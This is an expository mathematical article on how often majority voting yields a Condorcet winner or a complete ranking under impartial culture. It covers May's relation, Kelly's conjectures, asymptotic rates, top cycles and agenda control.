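1 − P(4, n) = 2[1 − P(3, n)],

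which is May's relation in another form.

The proof holds even though the sets of three are not independent, because expected numbers add up either way. The relation gives only the total r + w, which is the probability of a Condorcet winner. It is harder to find how much of that total comes from complete rankings and how much from winners above a cycle.

### Every even number of alternatives

Gehrlein and Fishburn showed in 1976 that May's relation is the first of a series. For odd n and any even m, P(m, n) is a linear combination of the probabilities for smaller odd numbers of alternatives, with coefficients that do not depend on n. This follows from the symmetry under reversal and the inclusion-exclusion argument that gives the limits for even m.

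Let qₖ be the probability that A beats k given rivals. By reversal, qₖ is also the probability that A loses to all k of them. With an odd number of voters, losing to a rival is the same as not beating it, so for five rivals inclusion and exclusion gives

q₅ = 1 − 5q₁ + 10q₂ − 10q₃ + 5q₄ − q₅.

Here q₁ is 1/2, and May's relation means that q₃ = (3/2)q₂ − 1/4. Substituting these leaves 2q₅ = 1 − 5q₂ + 5q₄. Since P(3, n) = 3q₂, P(5, n) = 5q₄ and P(6, n) = 6q₅,

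P(6, n) = 3 − 5P(3, n) + 3P(5, n).

For three voters this is 3 − 5 × 17/18 + 3 × 21/25 = 359/450, which Maassen and Bezembinder also obtained by direct calculation. With an even number of rivals, qₖ appears with a plus sign on both sides of the equation and cancels, so the method yields nothing for odd m.

The coefficients for the first five even values of m are as follows.

| m | Constant | P(3, n) | P(5, n) | P(7, n) | P(9, n) | P(11, n) |
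|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 2 | | | | |
| 6 | 3 | −5 | 3 | | | |
| 8 | −17 | 28 | −14 | 4 | | |
| 10 | 155 | −255 | 126 | −30 | 5 | |
| 12 | −2073 | 3410 | −1683 | 396 | −55 | 6 |

Each row adds up to 1 because a single voter always has a favourite, so every probability in the formula is 1 when n = 1.

The recursions halved the work, so Gehrlein's table lists only odd m. However, they need accurate inputs because their coefficients are large and alternate in sign, which amplifies rounding errors. Using probabilities rounded to five decimal places in the formula for twelve alternatives could give an answer that is off by almost 0.03.

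### Even numbers of voters

All of this assumes an odd electorate. The grouping by the position of A also works for even n, but A then needs at least n/2 + 1 votes to beat a rival, so a₁ + a₂ and a₁ + a₃ can be at most n/2 − 1. For four voters this limit is 1, the same as for three. The five cases are therefore the same as before with one more voter in the last group, and their terms are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The total is 12, and

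P(3, 4) = 12/27 = 4/9.

Adding a fourth member to a committee of three cuts the probability of a Condorcet winner from 94 to 44 per cent, and adding a fifth raises it back to 93 per cent. The drop at four is due to ties, not to more cyclic opinions. With four voters, any given pair of alternatives ties with probability 3/8, and an alternative that ties even one contest does not count as a winner.

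In 1979, J. J. Buckley and T. E. Westen distinguished three kinds of winner, which differ in how they treat ties. In their terms, which Gehrlein adopted, a strong winner beats every other alternative. A semi-strong winner loses to none and beats at least one. A weak winner loses to none, even if it ties with all of them. If one of two voters ranks the alternatives ABC and the other BAC, A and B tie and both beat C, so both are semi-strong winners and neither is strong. If the rankings are ABC and CBA, every pair ties and all three alternatives are weak winners.

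With three alternatives, the choice of definition makes the following difference.

| Voters | Strong winner exists | At least one weak winner exists |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 = 0.333 | 1 |
| 3 | 17/18 = 0.944 | 17/18 = 0.944 |
| 4 | 4/9 = 0.444 | 1 |
| 5 | 67/72 = 0.931 | 67/72 = 0.931 |
| 6 | 989/1944 = 0.509 | 1291/1296 = 0.996 |
| 7 | 0.925 | 0.925 |

A committee of four choosing among three alternatives always has a weak winner. Without one, there would be a majority cycle. Each of the cycle's three results would need at least three of the four votes, or nine in total. But each voter's ranking can agree with at most two of the three results, so four voters can supply at most eight votes.

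A ranking can agree with a cycle in at most two of its three comparisons, so six voters can supply at most twelve agreements, just enough for three results of four votes to two. A cycle therefore occurs only when each of the three rankings that agree with it in two comparisons has exactly two supporters. There are 90 ways to arrange this for each direction of the cycle, so 180 of the 46,656 profiles, or 5 in 1,296, have no weak winner.

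Fishburn and colleagues proved that, with three alternatives and an even number of voters, the probability that a given alternative is a strong winner rises as the number of voters increases, while the probability that it is a weak winner falls. Both approach the same limit as the probability that it wins with an odd number of voters, which approaches that limit from above.

The recursions fail for even n because an alternative can tie with a rival instead of beating it or losing to it. For four voters and four alternatives, May's relation would give a probability of −1/9, whereas the correct value is 197/576, or 0.342. Gehrlein and Fishburn showed that no other combination of this kind works for even n.

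### Kelly's conjectures

In all these values for odd electorates, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls when either the number of alternatives or the number of voters goes up. Duncan Black had already suggested in 1948 that majority winners become less frequent as alternatives are added. In 1974 the economist Jerry Kelly turned these tendencies into two conjectures. For odd electorates they are:

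- P(m, n) > P(m + 1, n) for n of three or more, so that an additional alternative makes a Condorcet winner less likely;
- P(m, n) > P(m, n + 2) for m of three or more, so that two additional voters do so as well.

Kelly's own version uses weak winners and covers most even electorates too. It leaves out a few small ones, because with two voters, or with four voters and three alternatives, a weak winner always exists and the probability cannot fall. The second conjecture adds voters in pairs to compare odd electorates with odd and even with even. Kelly proved that, with at least three alternatives, adding one voter makes a weak winner more likely when the new total is even and less likely when it is odd, except when a second voter joins a single voter.

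The first conjecture is not obvious, because a new alternative can beat the current winner but can also be the winner in a profile that had none. Proving the conjecture requires showing that adding an alternative removes more winners than it creates.

Fishburn, Gehrlein and Eric Maskin settled several cases in 1979. They announced the results in a two-page note, *A Progress Report on Kelly's Majority Conjectures*, and gave the proofs in the longer paper on Condorcet proportions. They proved that with three voters, each additional alternative lowers the probability, and that with three alternatives and an odd number of voters, each additional pair of voters lowers it.

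The proof for three alternatives starts from the fact that two new voters can change a result only if its margin was a single vote. Fishburn and colleagues therefore set aside every profile in which A won or lost by more, and compared the cases in which the new voters make A the Condorcet winner with those in which they stop A from being one. After cancellation, one inequality remained. It holds if, when n − 1 voters divide evenly between A and B, the margin between A and C is more likely to be zero than two votes in A's favour.

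To prove this, they pair each voter who prefers A to B with one who prefers B to A. The first prefers A to C with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. Each pair therefore adds two votes to A's margin over C with probability 2/9, subtracts two with probability 2/9, and leaves it unchanged with probability 5/9. The margin is the sum of these changes, and its most likely value is zero.

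May's relation extends the result to four alternatives, since P(4, n) falls whenever P(3, n) does. The recursions also prove parts of the first conjecture. P(4, n) is below P(3, n) because 2p − 1 is less than p for any probability p below 1. P(5, n) is also below P(3, n), because otherwise the formula for six alternatives would make P(6, n) at least 3 − 2P(5, n), which is more than 1.

For even n, the 1979 paper proves the second conjecture only for three alternatives and for electorates above some unspecified size. Its methods also could not show in general that a winner is less likely with five alternatives than with four. Fishburn and colleagues expected that "the more general cases will be extremely difficult to resolve", and suggested six alternatives as the next step. They showed that if P(6, n) always fell when two voters joined an odd electorate, P(5, n) would too, and P(6, n) would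 be below P(5, n).

Progress after that was slow. In 2005 Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari proved that the limit P(m, ∞) falls with every additional alternative. The first conjecture therefore holds for each m once the electorate is large enough, but their result doesn't show how large it must be, and the required size might depend on m.

*Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates* (Kim and Shin, October 2026) proved both conjectures for every odd n. Kim and Shin generate each voter's ranking by giving every alternative a random number between 0 and 1 and ranking higher numbers first. Once A's numbers from the n voters are fixed, each voter prefers A to a given rival with probability equal to that voter's number for A. A's contests are then independent, so if W is the probability that A beats a given rival, A beats all m − 1 rivals with probability Wᵐ⁻¹. P(m,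 n) is therefore m times the average of Wᵐ⁻¹ over all possible draws of A's numbers.

This makes the second conjecture easier to understand. The average of W is always 1/2, because A has an even chance in any single contest. The average of a higher power also depends on how much W varies from draw to draw. With one voter, W is that voter's number, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With more voters, W varies less, so A's chances against its different rivals are less closely connected and it is less likely to beat them all.

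To prove that every additional pair of voters has this effect, Kim and Shin compare electorates of n and n + 2 voters, both odd, by starting from one of n + 1. Removing a voter gives the smaller electorate, and adding one gives the larger. Either change affects A's contest with a rival only when the n + 1 voters are tied. This lets them write the difference P(m, n) − P(m, n + 2) as a sum of m − 2 terms, and they prove that each term is positive.

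For the first conjecture they set one voter aside, which again leaves an even number. Let w be the probability that A has a strict majority over a given rival among the remaining n − 1 voters, and τ the probability of a tie. Kim and Shin show that P(m, n) − P(m + 1, n) is the average of

[g(1 − w) − g(w)]/τ, where g(y) = yᵐ(1 − y).

The numerator is positive when w is below one half and negative when w is above it, and values equally far above and below one half cancel. The sign of the average therefore depends on whether the values below or above one half have more weight. Kim and Shin prove that the values below do. This is plausible because an even-sized group of voters can tie, which keeps its average probability of a strict majority below one half.

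Their theorem also shows that there is an error in the older figures. For five voters, Gehrlein's table lists 0.45983 with fifteen alternatives and 0.46521 with seventeen, but the theorem rules out such an increase. The neighbouring entries suggest that two digits were swapped and the first number should be 0.49583.

Both proofs depend on the possibility of a tie in the even group between or within the odd electorates, and Kim and Shin explain that this restricts their approach to odd n. The approach therefore does not cover Kelly's conjectures for even electorates and weak winners. Gehrlein records that Buckley and Westen extended Kelly's conjectures to strong winners, but the second conjecture is false for strong winners when n is even, because with three alternatives the probability of a strong winner rises from 4/9 with four voters to 989/1944 with six.

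## May's 1971 results for many alternatives

May (1971), in *Some mathematical remarks on the paradox of voting*, proved that for any fixed number of voters, three or more, the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of alternatives grows. Every table for small electorates shows the probability falling as alternatives are added, but a table can't establish the limit. With three voters, the probability is 0.84 for five alternatives and 0.68 for ten. Garman and Kamien, and DeMeyer and Plott, had conjectured from their calculations that the limit is zero, as Sauermann (2022) recounts in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*.

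The conjecture needed a proof because each new alternative is also a possible winner. P(m, n) is m times the probability that A beats every other alternative, so it goes to zero only if that probability falls faster than 1/m. A single voter ranks A first with probability exactly 1/m, so P(m, 1) = 1 for every m.

The rest of May's theorem follows easily from the result for three voters and later work. Kim and Shin's 2026 theorem implies that P(m, n) is below P(m, 3) for every odd n greater than three when m is at least three. If n is even, a Condorcet winner has at least n/2 + 1 votes in each contest. Removing any one voter leaves it at least n/2 votes out of n − 1, still a majority, so P(m, n) is at most P(m, n − 1). May had no proof that more voters make a winner less likely.

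### Three voters

For three voters May also found how fast the probability falls:

P(m, 3) ≈ π^1.5/(2√m) ≈ 2.78/√m.

Quadrupling the number of alternatives therefore roughly halves the chance of a winner. Gehrlein traces the exact double sum for P(m, 3) back to DeMeyer and Plott and to May, so May could well have worked from a similar sum. The independent scores that Kim and Shin used give a shorter derivation.

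Let x, y and z be the amounts by which A's numbers from the three voters fall short of 1. Then x is also the probability that the first voter ranks a given rival above A, and likewise for y and z. A rival beats A by standing above it on at least two ballots, which has probability xy + xz + yz − 2xyz. So

P(m, 3) = m × the average of (1 − xy − xz − yz + 2xyz)ᵐ⁻¹,

where x, y and z are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Maassen and Bezembinder evaluated an equivalent integral to get their exact fractions for three voters.

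When m is large, the power is close to zero unless xy, xz and yz are all of order 1/m or smaller, which typically means that x, y and z are each of order 1/√m. The term 2xyz is then negligible, and the power is close to exp(−m(xy + xz + yz)). Setting x = a/√m, y = b/√m and z = c/√m takes m out of the integral, and

√m × P(m, 3) → ∫∫∫ exp(−ab − ac − bc) da db dc, over all positive a, b and c.

Integrating over c leaves exp(−ab)/(a + b). Substituting a = reˢ and b = re⁻ˢ turns the remaining integral into the product of ∫ exp(−r²) dr over positive r, which is √π/2, and ∫ ds/cosh s over all real s, which is π. The product is π^1.5/2, or about 2.784.

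The square root also reflects how high A has to rank. With 100 alternatives, A has to be in roughly the top ten on all three ballots. A given alternative has a 1/1,000 probability of doing so, which means that the expected number of qualifying alternatives is 0.1. With 10,000 alternatives, the cut-off is roughly the top hundred, the probability is 1/1,000,000, and the expected number is 0.01.

For short lists the formula is poor. With seven alternatives it gives 1.05, which isn't even a probability, and with 25 it gives 0.557, whereas the exact value in Gehrlein's table is 0.475. Most of the gap comes from two simplifications. The integral runs to infinity although every ballot has a bottom, and this adds about 1/m for each of the three ballots. It also counts a rival who is above A on all three ballots three times instead of once, which takes away about 1/m. Correcting for both gives

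P(m, 3) ≈ 2.784/√m − 2/m.

This yields 0.477 for 25 alternatives. It is accurate even for three, giving 0.941 when the exact value is 17/18, or 0.944. The correction also shows that the simple formula becomes accurate slowly. Its error relative to the main term shrinks only as 1/√m and takes about 5,000 alternatives to fall to 1 per cent.

May remarked that with few voters the limit is "attained very slowly". With three voters and 700 alternatives, the chance of a Condorcet winner is still above one in ten, and it falls to one in a hundred only at about 77,000 alternatives. For five or more voters, the rate at which this chance falls was unknown until Sauermann found it in 2022.

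### A very large electorate

May's other limit takes the electorate to infinity first and lengthens the list afterwards. The starting point is the integral from the large-electorate calculation:

P(m, ∞) = (m/√π) ∫ Φ(t)ᵐ⁻¹ e^(−t²) dt.

In this form it is hard to see how the probability behaves, because m appears both in front of the integral and in the exponent. Integration by parts, which Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari applied in 2005, removes the difficulty. Let φ(t) = e^(−t²/2)/√(2π) be the bell curve itself, which is the derivative of Φ(t). Since e^(−t²) equals √(2π) φ(t) e^(−t²/2),

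P(m, ∞) = √2 ∫ [m Φ(t)ᵐ⁻¹ φ(t)] e^(−t²/2) dt.

The expression in square brackets is the derivative of Φ(t)ᵐ. Integrating it and differentiating the other factor gives

P(m, ∞) = √2 ∫ Φ(t)ᵐ t e^(−t²/2) dt = 2√π ∫ t Φ(t)ᵐ φ(t) dt.

The last integral is almost an average. If we draw m + 1 independent standard normal variables, the largest has density (m + 1) Φ(t)ᵐ φ(t), because any of the m + 1 can be the largest and the other m must all lie below it. Writing E(j) for the expected largest of j such variables, we get

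P(m, ∞) = 2√π × E(m + 1)/(m + 1).

For two alternatives, E(3) is 3/(2√π) and the formula gives exactly 1, as it should. For three, E(4) is 1.0294 and the formula gives 0.9123, Guilbaud's figure. For 25, E(26) is 1.982 and the formula gives 0.270. The identity also helps explain why Ruben's 1954 paper on ranked values in normal samples contained the numbers that voting theorists needed.

Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari used the same integral to prove that P(m, ∞) falls with every added alternative. Combine the contributions from t and −t, and write z for Φ(t), which is above one half when t is positive. The integral becomes

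P(m, ∞) = 2√π ∫ t φ(t) [zᵐ − (1 − z)ᵐ] dt, over positive t.

Increasing m to m + 1 reduces the square bracket by z(1 − z)[zᵐ⁻¹ − (1 − z)ᵐ⁻¹]. When m is at least 2, this reduction is positive at every t, so the integral decreases.

### How fast it falls

The largest of j normal variables grows very slowly with j. A rough estimate of its size is the height h that one of the j variables exceeds on average, which means that j × [1 − Φ(h)] = 1. For large h, the tail 1 − Φ(h) is close to e^(−h²/2)/(h√(2π)). The exponential dominates, so h²/2 is roughly ln j, and E(j) is roughly √(2 ln j). The identity then gives

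P(m, ∞) ≈ √(8π ln m)/m.

The next table compares this and the three-voter rate with the actual probabilities.

| Alternatives (m) | P(m, 3) | 2.784/√m | P(m, ∞) | √(8π ln m)/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.270 | 0.360 |
| 100 | 0.258 | 0.278 | 0.088 | 0.108 |
| 1,000 | 0.0860 | 0.0880 | 0.0115 | 0.0132 |

The approximation for the infinite electorate is the worse of the two. It is 33 per cent too high with 25 alternatives, 15 per cent with 1,000, and still about 8 per cent with a million. The reason is that √(2 ln j) overstates the expected maximum by an amount that hardly shrinks over this range. A standard refinement replaces √(2 ln m) with

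√(2 ln m) − (ln ln m + 1.38)/(2√(2 ln m)),

which brings the estimate for 1,000 alternatives down to 0.0116.

The earlier finding that the number of voters matters little holds only for short lists, as the table also shows. With 1,000 alternatives, a winner is more than seven times as likely with three voters as with infinitely many. The chance of a winner falls below 1% before the list reaches 1,200 alternatives with infinitely many voters, but only at about 77,000 with three.

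May seems not to have stated the result with the logarithm. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari report it as convergence to zero "at the rate of 1/m", and Gehrlein's survey gives only the limit, zero. The power of m is right, but m × P(m, ∞) doesn't approach a constant. It is 6.8 for 25 alternatives, 8.8 for 100 and 11.5 for 1,000, and it keeps growing like √(ln m). The sharper rate follows from the identity and the well-known behaviour of normal maxima.

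According to Caizergues and colleagues, May obtained the result by the saddle-point method, which estimates an integral from the neighbourhood of the point where its integrand is largest. In this integral, t is A's general standing with the electorate divided by √2, so that point shows how high A's standing must be to beat many rivals. With 25 alternatives, the integrand is largest where A's standing is 2.2 standard deviations above average, and with 1,000 alternatives, where it is 4.1 above.

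The standings needed to beat every rival are higher than the best standing expected on the list. The margin of A over B equals A's standing, minus B's standing, plus a chance element specific to that pair, and each of the three contributes a third of the variance. The best of 1,000 standings averages about 3.2. An alternative at that level may be the strongest on the list, but any of 999 separate chance elements can make it lose a contest. An alternative with a standing of 4.1 beats all 999 rivals about one time in six. Only about one alternative in 50,000 stands that high, so a list of 1,000 contains one about 2 per cent of the time.

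Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari thought May's proof "complicated and difficult to understand" and offered a shorter one. They applied the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the integral of a product by the integrals of the squared factors. Their argument gives

P(m, ∞) ≤ 2√π/√(2m + 1),

although the constant they print is about two and a half times larger than it needs to be. This is enough to prove that the limit is zero, but it is far from the true size. For 1,000 alternatives the bound is 0.079, about seven times the actual probability.

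Better bounds came only recently. Pittel (2025), in *On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner*, credits Élie de Panafieu with a bound of order (ln m)^1.5/m and improves it to order √(ln m) × ln ln m/m. Pittel starts with the same integration by parts, then splits the remaining integral into three ranges and bounds each. The middle range, around the peak of the integrand, produces the extra factor ln ln m. Recognising the integral as an expected maximum shows that this factor is unnecessary. Pittel's main argument, which concerns voters and alternatives increasing together, still works with the factor included.

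### Why winners are not rarer

Both declines are much slower than that of m/2ᵐ⁻¹, the probability for separate coin tosses, which nearly halves with each alternative added to a long list.

This formula describes voters who don't hold rankings. Gehrlein credits May with the first work on such voters and calls this kind of electorate a random culture. Each voter decides each pair at random, independently of the other pairs, and so may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. With three alternatives, a quarter of such voters would themselves have cyclic preferences. The formula is the same for any odd number of voters, because the majority of an odd number of fair coin tosses is itself a fair coin toss.

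Harrison-Trainor (2020) notes in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* that when voters rank the alternatives, A's victory over one rival is positively correlated with its victory over another.

This effect accumulates as the list gets longer. If A has already beaten k rivals, the probability that it beats another is the probability of beating k + 1 given rivals divided by the probability of beating k of them. The values of P(m, n) are enough to calculate this, because P(m, n)/m is the probability of beating m − 1 given rivals.

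| Rivals already beaten | One voter | Three voters | Very large electorate | Separate coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.630 | 0.608 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.706 | 0.678 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.756 | 0.726 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.833 | 0.791 | 0.762 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.900 | 0.868 | 0.844 | 0.500 |

Each win is evidence that the voters have placed A high, and an alternative that they have placed high will probably win the next contest too. In terms of independent scores, A's numbers from the voters fix its probability w of beating any one rival, and the chance of beating k rivals is the average of wᵏ. Higher powers give more weight to the draws in which w is large. The ratio of one average to the one before it therefore keeps rising, whatever the number of voters. Gehrlein's survey includes an inequality that expresses part of this for the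 infinite electorate:

P(m, ∞) > m/(2(m − 1)) × P(m − 1, ∞), for m above 2.

Dividing both sides by m shows that an alternative's probability of beating m − 1 rivals is more than half its probability of beating m − 2. An alternative that has beaten m − 2 rivals therefore always has a better than even chance of beating the last one.

After A has beaten k alternatives, where k is large, its chance of losing the next contest is about 1/k with one voter, 1.5/k with three and slightly less than 2/k in a very large electorate. Because this chance shrinks as A's wins add up, A's probability of beating every other alternative falls only as a power of m, apart from the logarithm. If coin tosses decided the contests, the chance of losing would stay at one half and the probability of beating every alternative would fall exponentially.

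Across the table, the advantage A gets from past wins shrinks as the number of voters grows. It never disappears, because the correlation between A's margins is 1/3 for any number of voters.

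## How often majority voting ranks every alternative, 1970 to 1981

With four or more alternatives, majority voting can produce a Condorcet winner and still cycle among the other alternatives, so it ranks every alternative less often than it produces a winner. Let R(m, n) be the probability of a complete ranking under impartial culture.

### Four alternatives

DeMeyer and Plott published the earliest exact values in 1970. Their formula for four alternatives is a sum over 24 indices. Gehrlein reports that they managed to evaluate it only for three voters, getting 0.8298, and for five voters, getting 0.7896.

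In 1978 Gehrlein and Fishburn found a much shorter route, which Harrison-Trainor explains. Suppose that A and B each beat both C and D. However A fares against B, and C against D, the result is a complete ranking with A and B in the top two places. Every complete ranking has exactly one such top pair, and four alternatives contain six pairs, so for odd n

R(4, n) = 6 × Pr(A and B each beat both C and D).

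With three voters, this event requires each of the four results to be reversed on at most one ballot. That happens in 1,912 of the 13,824 profiles, so R(4, 3) = 6 × 1,912/13,824 = 239/288, or 0.8299. The same count for five voters gives 14,557/18,432, or 0.7898, so DeMeyer and Plott's second figure is slightly too low.

For a very large electorate we need the probability that four normal variables are all positive. Besides the familiar correlation of 1/3 between margins that share an alternative, there are now pairs that share none, such as A over C and B over D, and these have correlation zero. The result is

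R(4, ∞) = 3/8 + (3/π) arcsin(1/3) + (6/π²) J,

where J = ∫ arcsin(x/(1 − 2x²)) / √(1 − x²) dx, from x = 0 to x = 1/3, is about 0.0657. The three terms are 0.37500, 0.32452 and 0.03994, which add up to 0.73946.

The probabilities of the other kinds of tournament follow by subtraction. A Condorcet winner exists with probability 0.82452, so the probability that a winner beats three alternatives that form a cycle is 0.82452 − 0.73946 = 0.08506. By the reversal symmetry behind May's relation, a three-way cycle whose members all beat a loser has the same probability. A cycle through all four alternatives has the remaining probability, 1 − 0.73946 − 2 × 0.08506 = 0.09042.

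| Majority relation on four alternatives | Three voters | Five voters | Very large electorate | Separate coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking | 83.0% | 79.0% | 73.9% | 37.5% |
| Winner above a three-way cycle | 5.9% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Three-way cycle above a loser | 5.9% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Cycle through all four | 5.2% | 6.8% | 9.0% | 37.5% |

When a large electorate chooses among four alternatives, majority voting thus produces a cycle among at least three of them 26 per cent of the time. In about a third of those cases, the cycle involves only three alternatives and the fourth is a Condorcet winner.

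Three alternatives are also more likely to form a cycle when they have all lost to a fourth. The probability is then 0.08506/0.82452, or 10.3 per cent, compared with 8.8 per cent for three alternatives taken alone. The fourth's victories are partly evidence that none of the other three ranks very high with the voters overall. Their overall standings are then closer together than usual, so the results of the majority votes between them are less predictable.

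### Longer lists

Kelly (1974), in *Voting Anomalies, the Number of Voters, and the Number of Alternatives*, proved two results about complete rankings for odd electorates of three or more. R(m, n) falls with every added alternative from m = 2 onwards, and, when m is at least three, it also falls with every added pair of voters. The corresponding statements about winners remained conjectures until 2026.

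The result about alternatives is much easier to prove for rankings. Deleting an alternative from a complete ranking leaves a complete ranking, so adding an alternative can destroy a complete ranking but can't create one, whereas it can create a Condorcet winner. Gehrlein also points out that Kelly's result about pairs of voters already includes the three-alternative theorem that Fishburn and colleagues proved in 1979.

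According to Gehrlein's survey, J. M. Blin proved in 1973 that R(m, ∞) goes to zero as m grows. This follows from May's theorem, since the top alternative in a complete ranking is a Condorcet winner. But the probability of a complete ranking falls much faster than the probability of a winner. If 20 alternatives are split into four groups of five, a random ballot orders each group independently of the others, and the majority relation can rank all 20 only if it ranks every group. Harrison-Trainor computed R(5, ∞) as 0.527, so R(20, ∞) is at most 0.527⁴, or 7.7 per cent, compared with about 32 per cent for a Condorcet winner among 20 alternatives. The same argument shows that for any odd electorate of three or more, R(m, n) falls at least exponentially in m.

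The true rate is faster still. Mossel (2009), in *Gaussian bounds for noise correlation of functions*, proved that

R(m, ∞) = exp(−Θ(m^(5/3))),

where Θ means that for large m the exponent stays between two fixed positive multiples of m^(5/3).

Mossel found this surprising. The chance of a winner among m alternatives is roughly 1/m, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of m. If, after finding a winner, the chance of another among the remaining m − 1 were still roughly 1/(m − 1), and so on down the list, a complete ranking would have a probability of about 1/m!, and the exponent would grow only like m ln m. But these events are strongly negatively correlated. The rise from 8.8 to 10.3 per cent with four alternatives is a small example of this.

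The power 5/3 comes from balancing two probabilities. As before, A's margin over B is split into the two standings and a chance element, here scaled so that each of the three has variance 1. If the standings of m alternatives lie in a range of width L, about m²/L pairs are within 1 of each other. Each such pair has a fixed chance of finishing in the wrong order, so the probability of no upset is about exp(−m²/L), apart from constants in the exponent. A wider range makes upsets less likely, but the standings are normal variables, and the probability that most of them reach a size of order L is only about exp(−mL²). The two exponents balance when L is m^(1/3), and both are then m^(5/3). With separate coin tosses, there are no standings to spread out, and the exponent grows like m².

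### One cycle through everything

Even if majority voting almost never produces a winner or a ranking from a long list of alternatives, it might still narrow the choice to a few that cycle among themselves and beat all the rest. The top cycle is the smallest set whose members all beat every alternative outside it. When a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only member of the top cycle.

Bell (1978), in *What happens when majority rule breaks down?*, calculated the size of the top cycle for large electorates. If there is no Condorcet winner, this set is always more likely to contain all m alternatives, or all but one, than any number from 3 to m − 2. Harrison-Trainor's later figures for five alternatives agree with this.

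| Alternatives in the top cycle | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.2% | 82.5% | 74.9% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 8.5% | 6.8% |
| 4 | – | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| 5 | – | – | 10.0% |

As m grows, the probability that the top cycle contains every alternative approaches 1. Bell proved this in 1981 in *A Random Voting Graph Almost Surely has a Hamiltonian Cycle*. A Hamiltonian cycle passes through every point of a diagram exactly once. Graph theorists already knew that nearly all tournaments have one when every tournament is equally likely. Fey explains in *Choosing from a Large Tournament* that random rankings are harder to handle because the contests are not independent, and that Bell addressed this with Niemi and Weisberg's normal approximation.

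The theorem has a short explanation in terms of standings. Once the standings are fixed, the contests are independent. About 68 per cent of alternatives have standings between −1 and 1, and any member of this middle group beats any other with probability at least 2.3 per cent. So for any two members A and B, each other member C has at least a 0.05 per cent chance of losing to A and beating B. When the group is large enough, it is almost certain that every pair has such a C, so a chain of majorities leads from any member to any other.

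An alternative with a very high standing easily beats members of the middle group, but it also loses to some alternatives. With 1,000 alternatives, the one with the highest standing loses to about ten others, and this number grows roughly like √m. Most of those that beat it have about half its standing. They in turn lose to alternatives with about half of theirs, and so on down to the middle. The reverse holds for alternatives with very low standings. Chains of majorities therefore connect every alternative to the middle group in both directions.

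These chains guarantee a single cycle through all the alternatives, because any cycle that leaves some out can be made longer. If an alternative outside the cycle loses to one member and beats another, then somewhere around the cycle a member that beats it comes just before a member that it beats, and it fits between them. Otherwise, every outside alternative either beats all the members or loses to all of them. Since chains lead out of the cycle and back, some outside alternative that loses to all the members must beat one that beats them all, and these two fit together between any two consecutive members.

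### Agenda control

When one cycle runs through every alternative, whoever sets the order of votes can obtain any outcome. To get A adopted, the agenda setter lists the alternatives in cycle order starting from A, so that A beats B, B beats C, and so on to Y, which beats Z. The first vote is between Y and Z, and the other alternatives enter in reverse order, with A last. Each new alternative beats the previous winner. This extends the three-alternative agenda to a list of any length, and no alternative has to be introduced more than once.

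The setter must know the majority results, and voters must vote for whichever alternative they prefer at each stage, because voters who look ahead can upset the plan. The list of alternatives must also be long, because with only five, a large electorate has a cycle through all of them just 10 per cent of the time. With 25, the figure is at most 73 per cent, because a Condorcet winner still exists 27 per cent of the time.

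McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved a similar theorem for alternatives that are points in a space, such as budgets that divide money among several programmes. If the space has several dimensions, majority cycles can generally be expected to include virtually all of it. A sequence of majority votes then leads from almost any point to almost any other.

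Theorists have proposed narrower sets for groups to choose from, such as the uncovered set, which contains the alternatives that no other alternative covers. A covers B if A beats B and everything that B beats. Fey proved that when all tournaments are equally likely, the uncovered set also almost always contains every alternative in a long list, and conjectured that the same holds for random rankings.

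The conjecture fails for a very large electorate. If A is the alternative with the highest standing and B the one with the lowest, A almost certainly beats B. A then covers B unless some third alternative beats A and loses to B. Any given alternative is extremely unlikely to do both, and the expected number that do is at most about 1/m. Majority comparisons therefore still give grounds for rejecting some alternatives, even though an agenda setter could get any of them adopted.

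### Why cyclic margins are less likely

Bell's theorem concerns only who wins each contest. Harrison-Trainor also analysed the size of the margins and concluded that more cyclic sets of margins are less likely to arise, which at first seems to contradict Bell's theorem.

The analysis splits every set of margins into a part due to overall strength and a cyclic part. In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, A beats B by 6 votes, B beats C by 24 and C beats A by 10. Adding up each alternative's margins, with losses as negative numbers, gives −4 for A, 18 for B and −14 for C. For each pair, the part due to overall strength is the difference between these totals divided by the number of alternatives, and the rest of the margin is cyclic.

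| Contest | Margin | Due to overall strength | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 6 | −7⅓ | 13⅓ |
| B over C | 24 | 10⅔ | 13⅓ |
| C over A | 10 | −3⅓ | 13⅓ |

On strength alone, B would beat A and A would beat C, but the cyclic part is large enough to reverse both results. With more alternatives, the cyclic part can differ from pair to pair, but each alternative's cyclic gains and losses always cancel out. This split comes from graph homology, a branch of mathematics in which the possible cyclic parts make up the cycle space and the possible strength parts make up the cut space.

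In a large electorate, with margins divided by √n, the strength and cyclic parts of the margins are independent and normal. Harrison-Trainor's proof shows that the variance is 1/3 in every cyclic direction and (m + 1)/3 in every direction of strength. In the formula for margins in terms of standings, the chance elements contribute 1/3 in every direction, and differences in standing add m/3 only in directions of strength. For a fixed sum of squared margins, the probability density is therefore lower when more of that sum is cyclic.

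This is compatible with Bell's theorem because, although each cyclic pattern is unlikely, margins can be cyclic in many more ways than they can reflect strength. With m alternatives, strength has m − 1 independent directions and the cyclic part has (m − 1)(m − 2)/2, so ten alternatives give 9 and 36. Multiplying these counts by the variances shows that the cyclic part accounts for (m − 2)/(3m) of the expected sum of squared margins. This share rises from 11 per cent for three alternatives to 27 per cent for ten, and is close to a third for very long lists.

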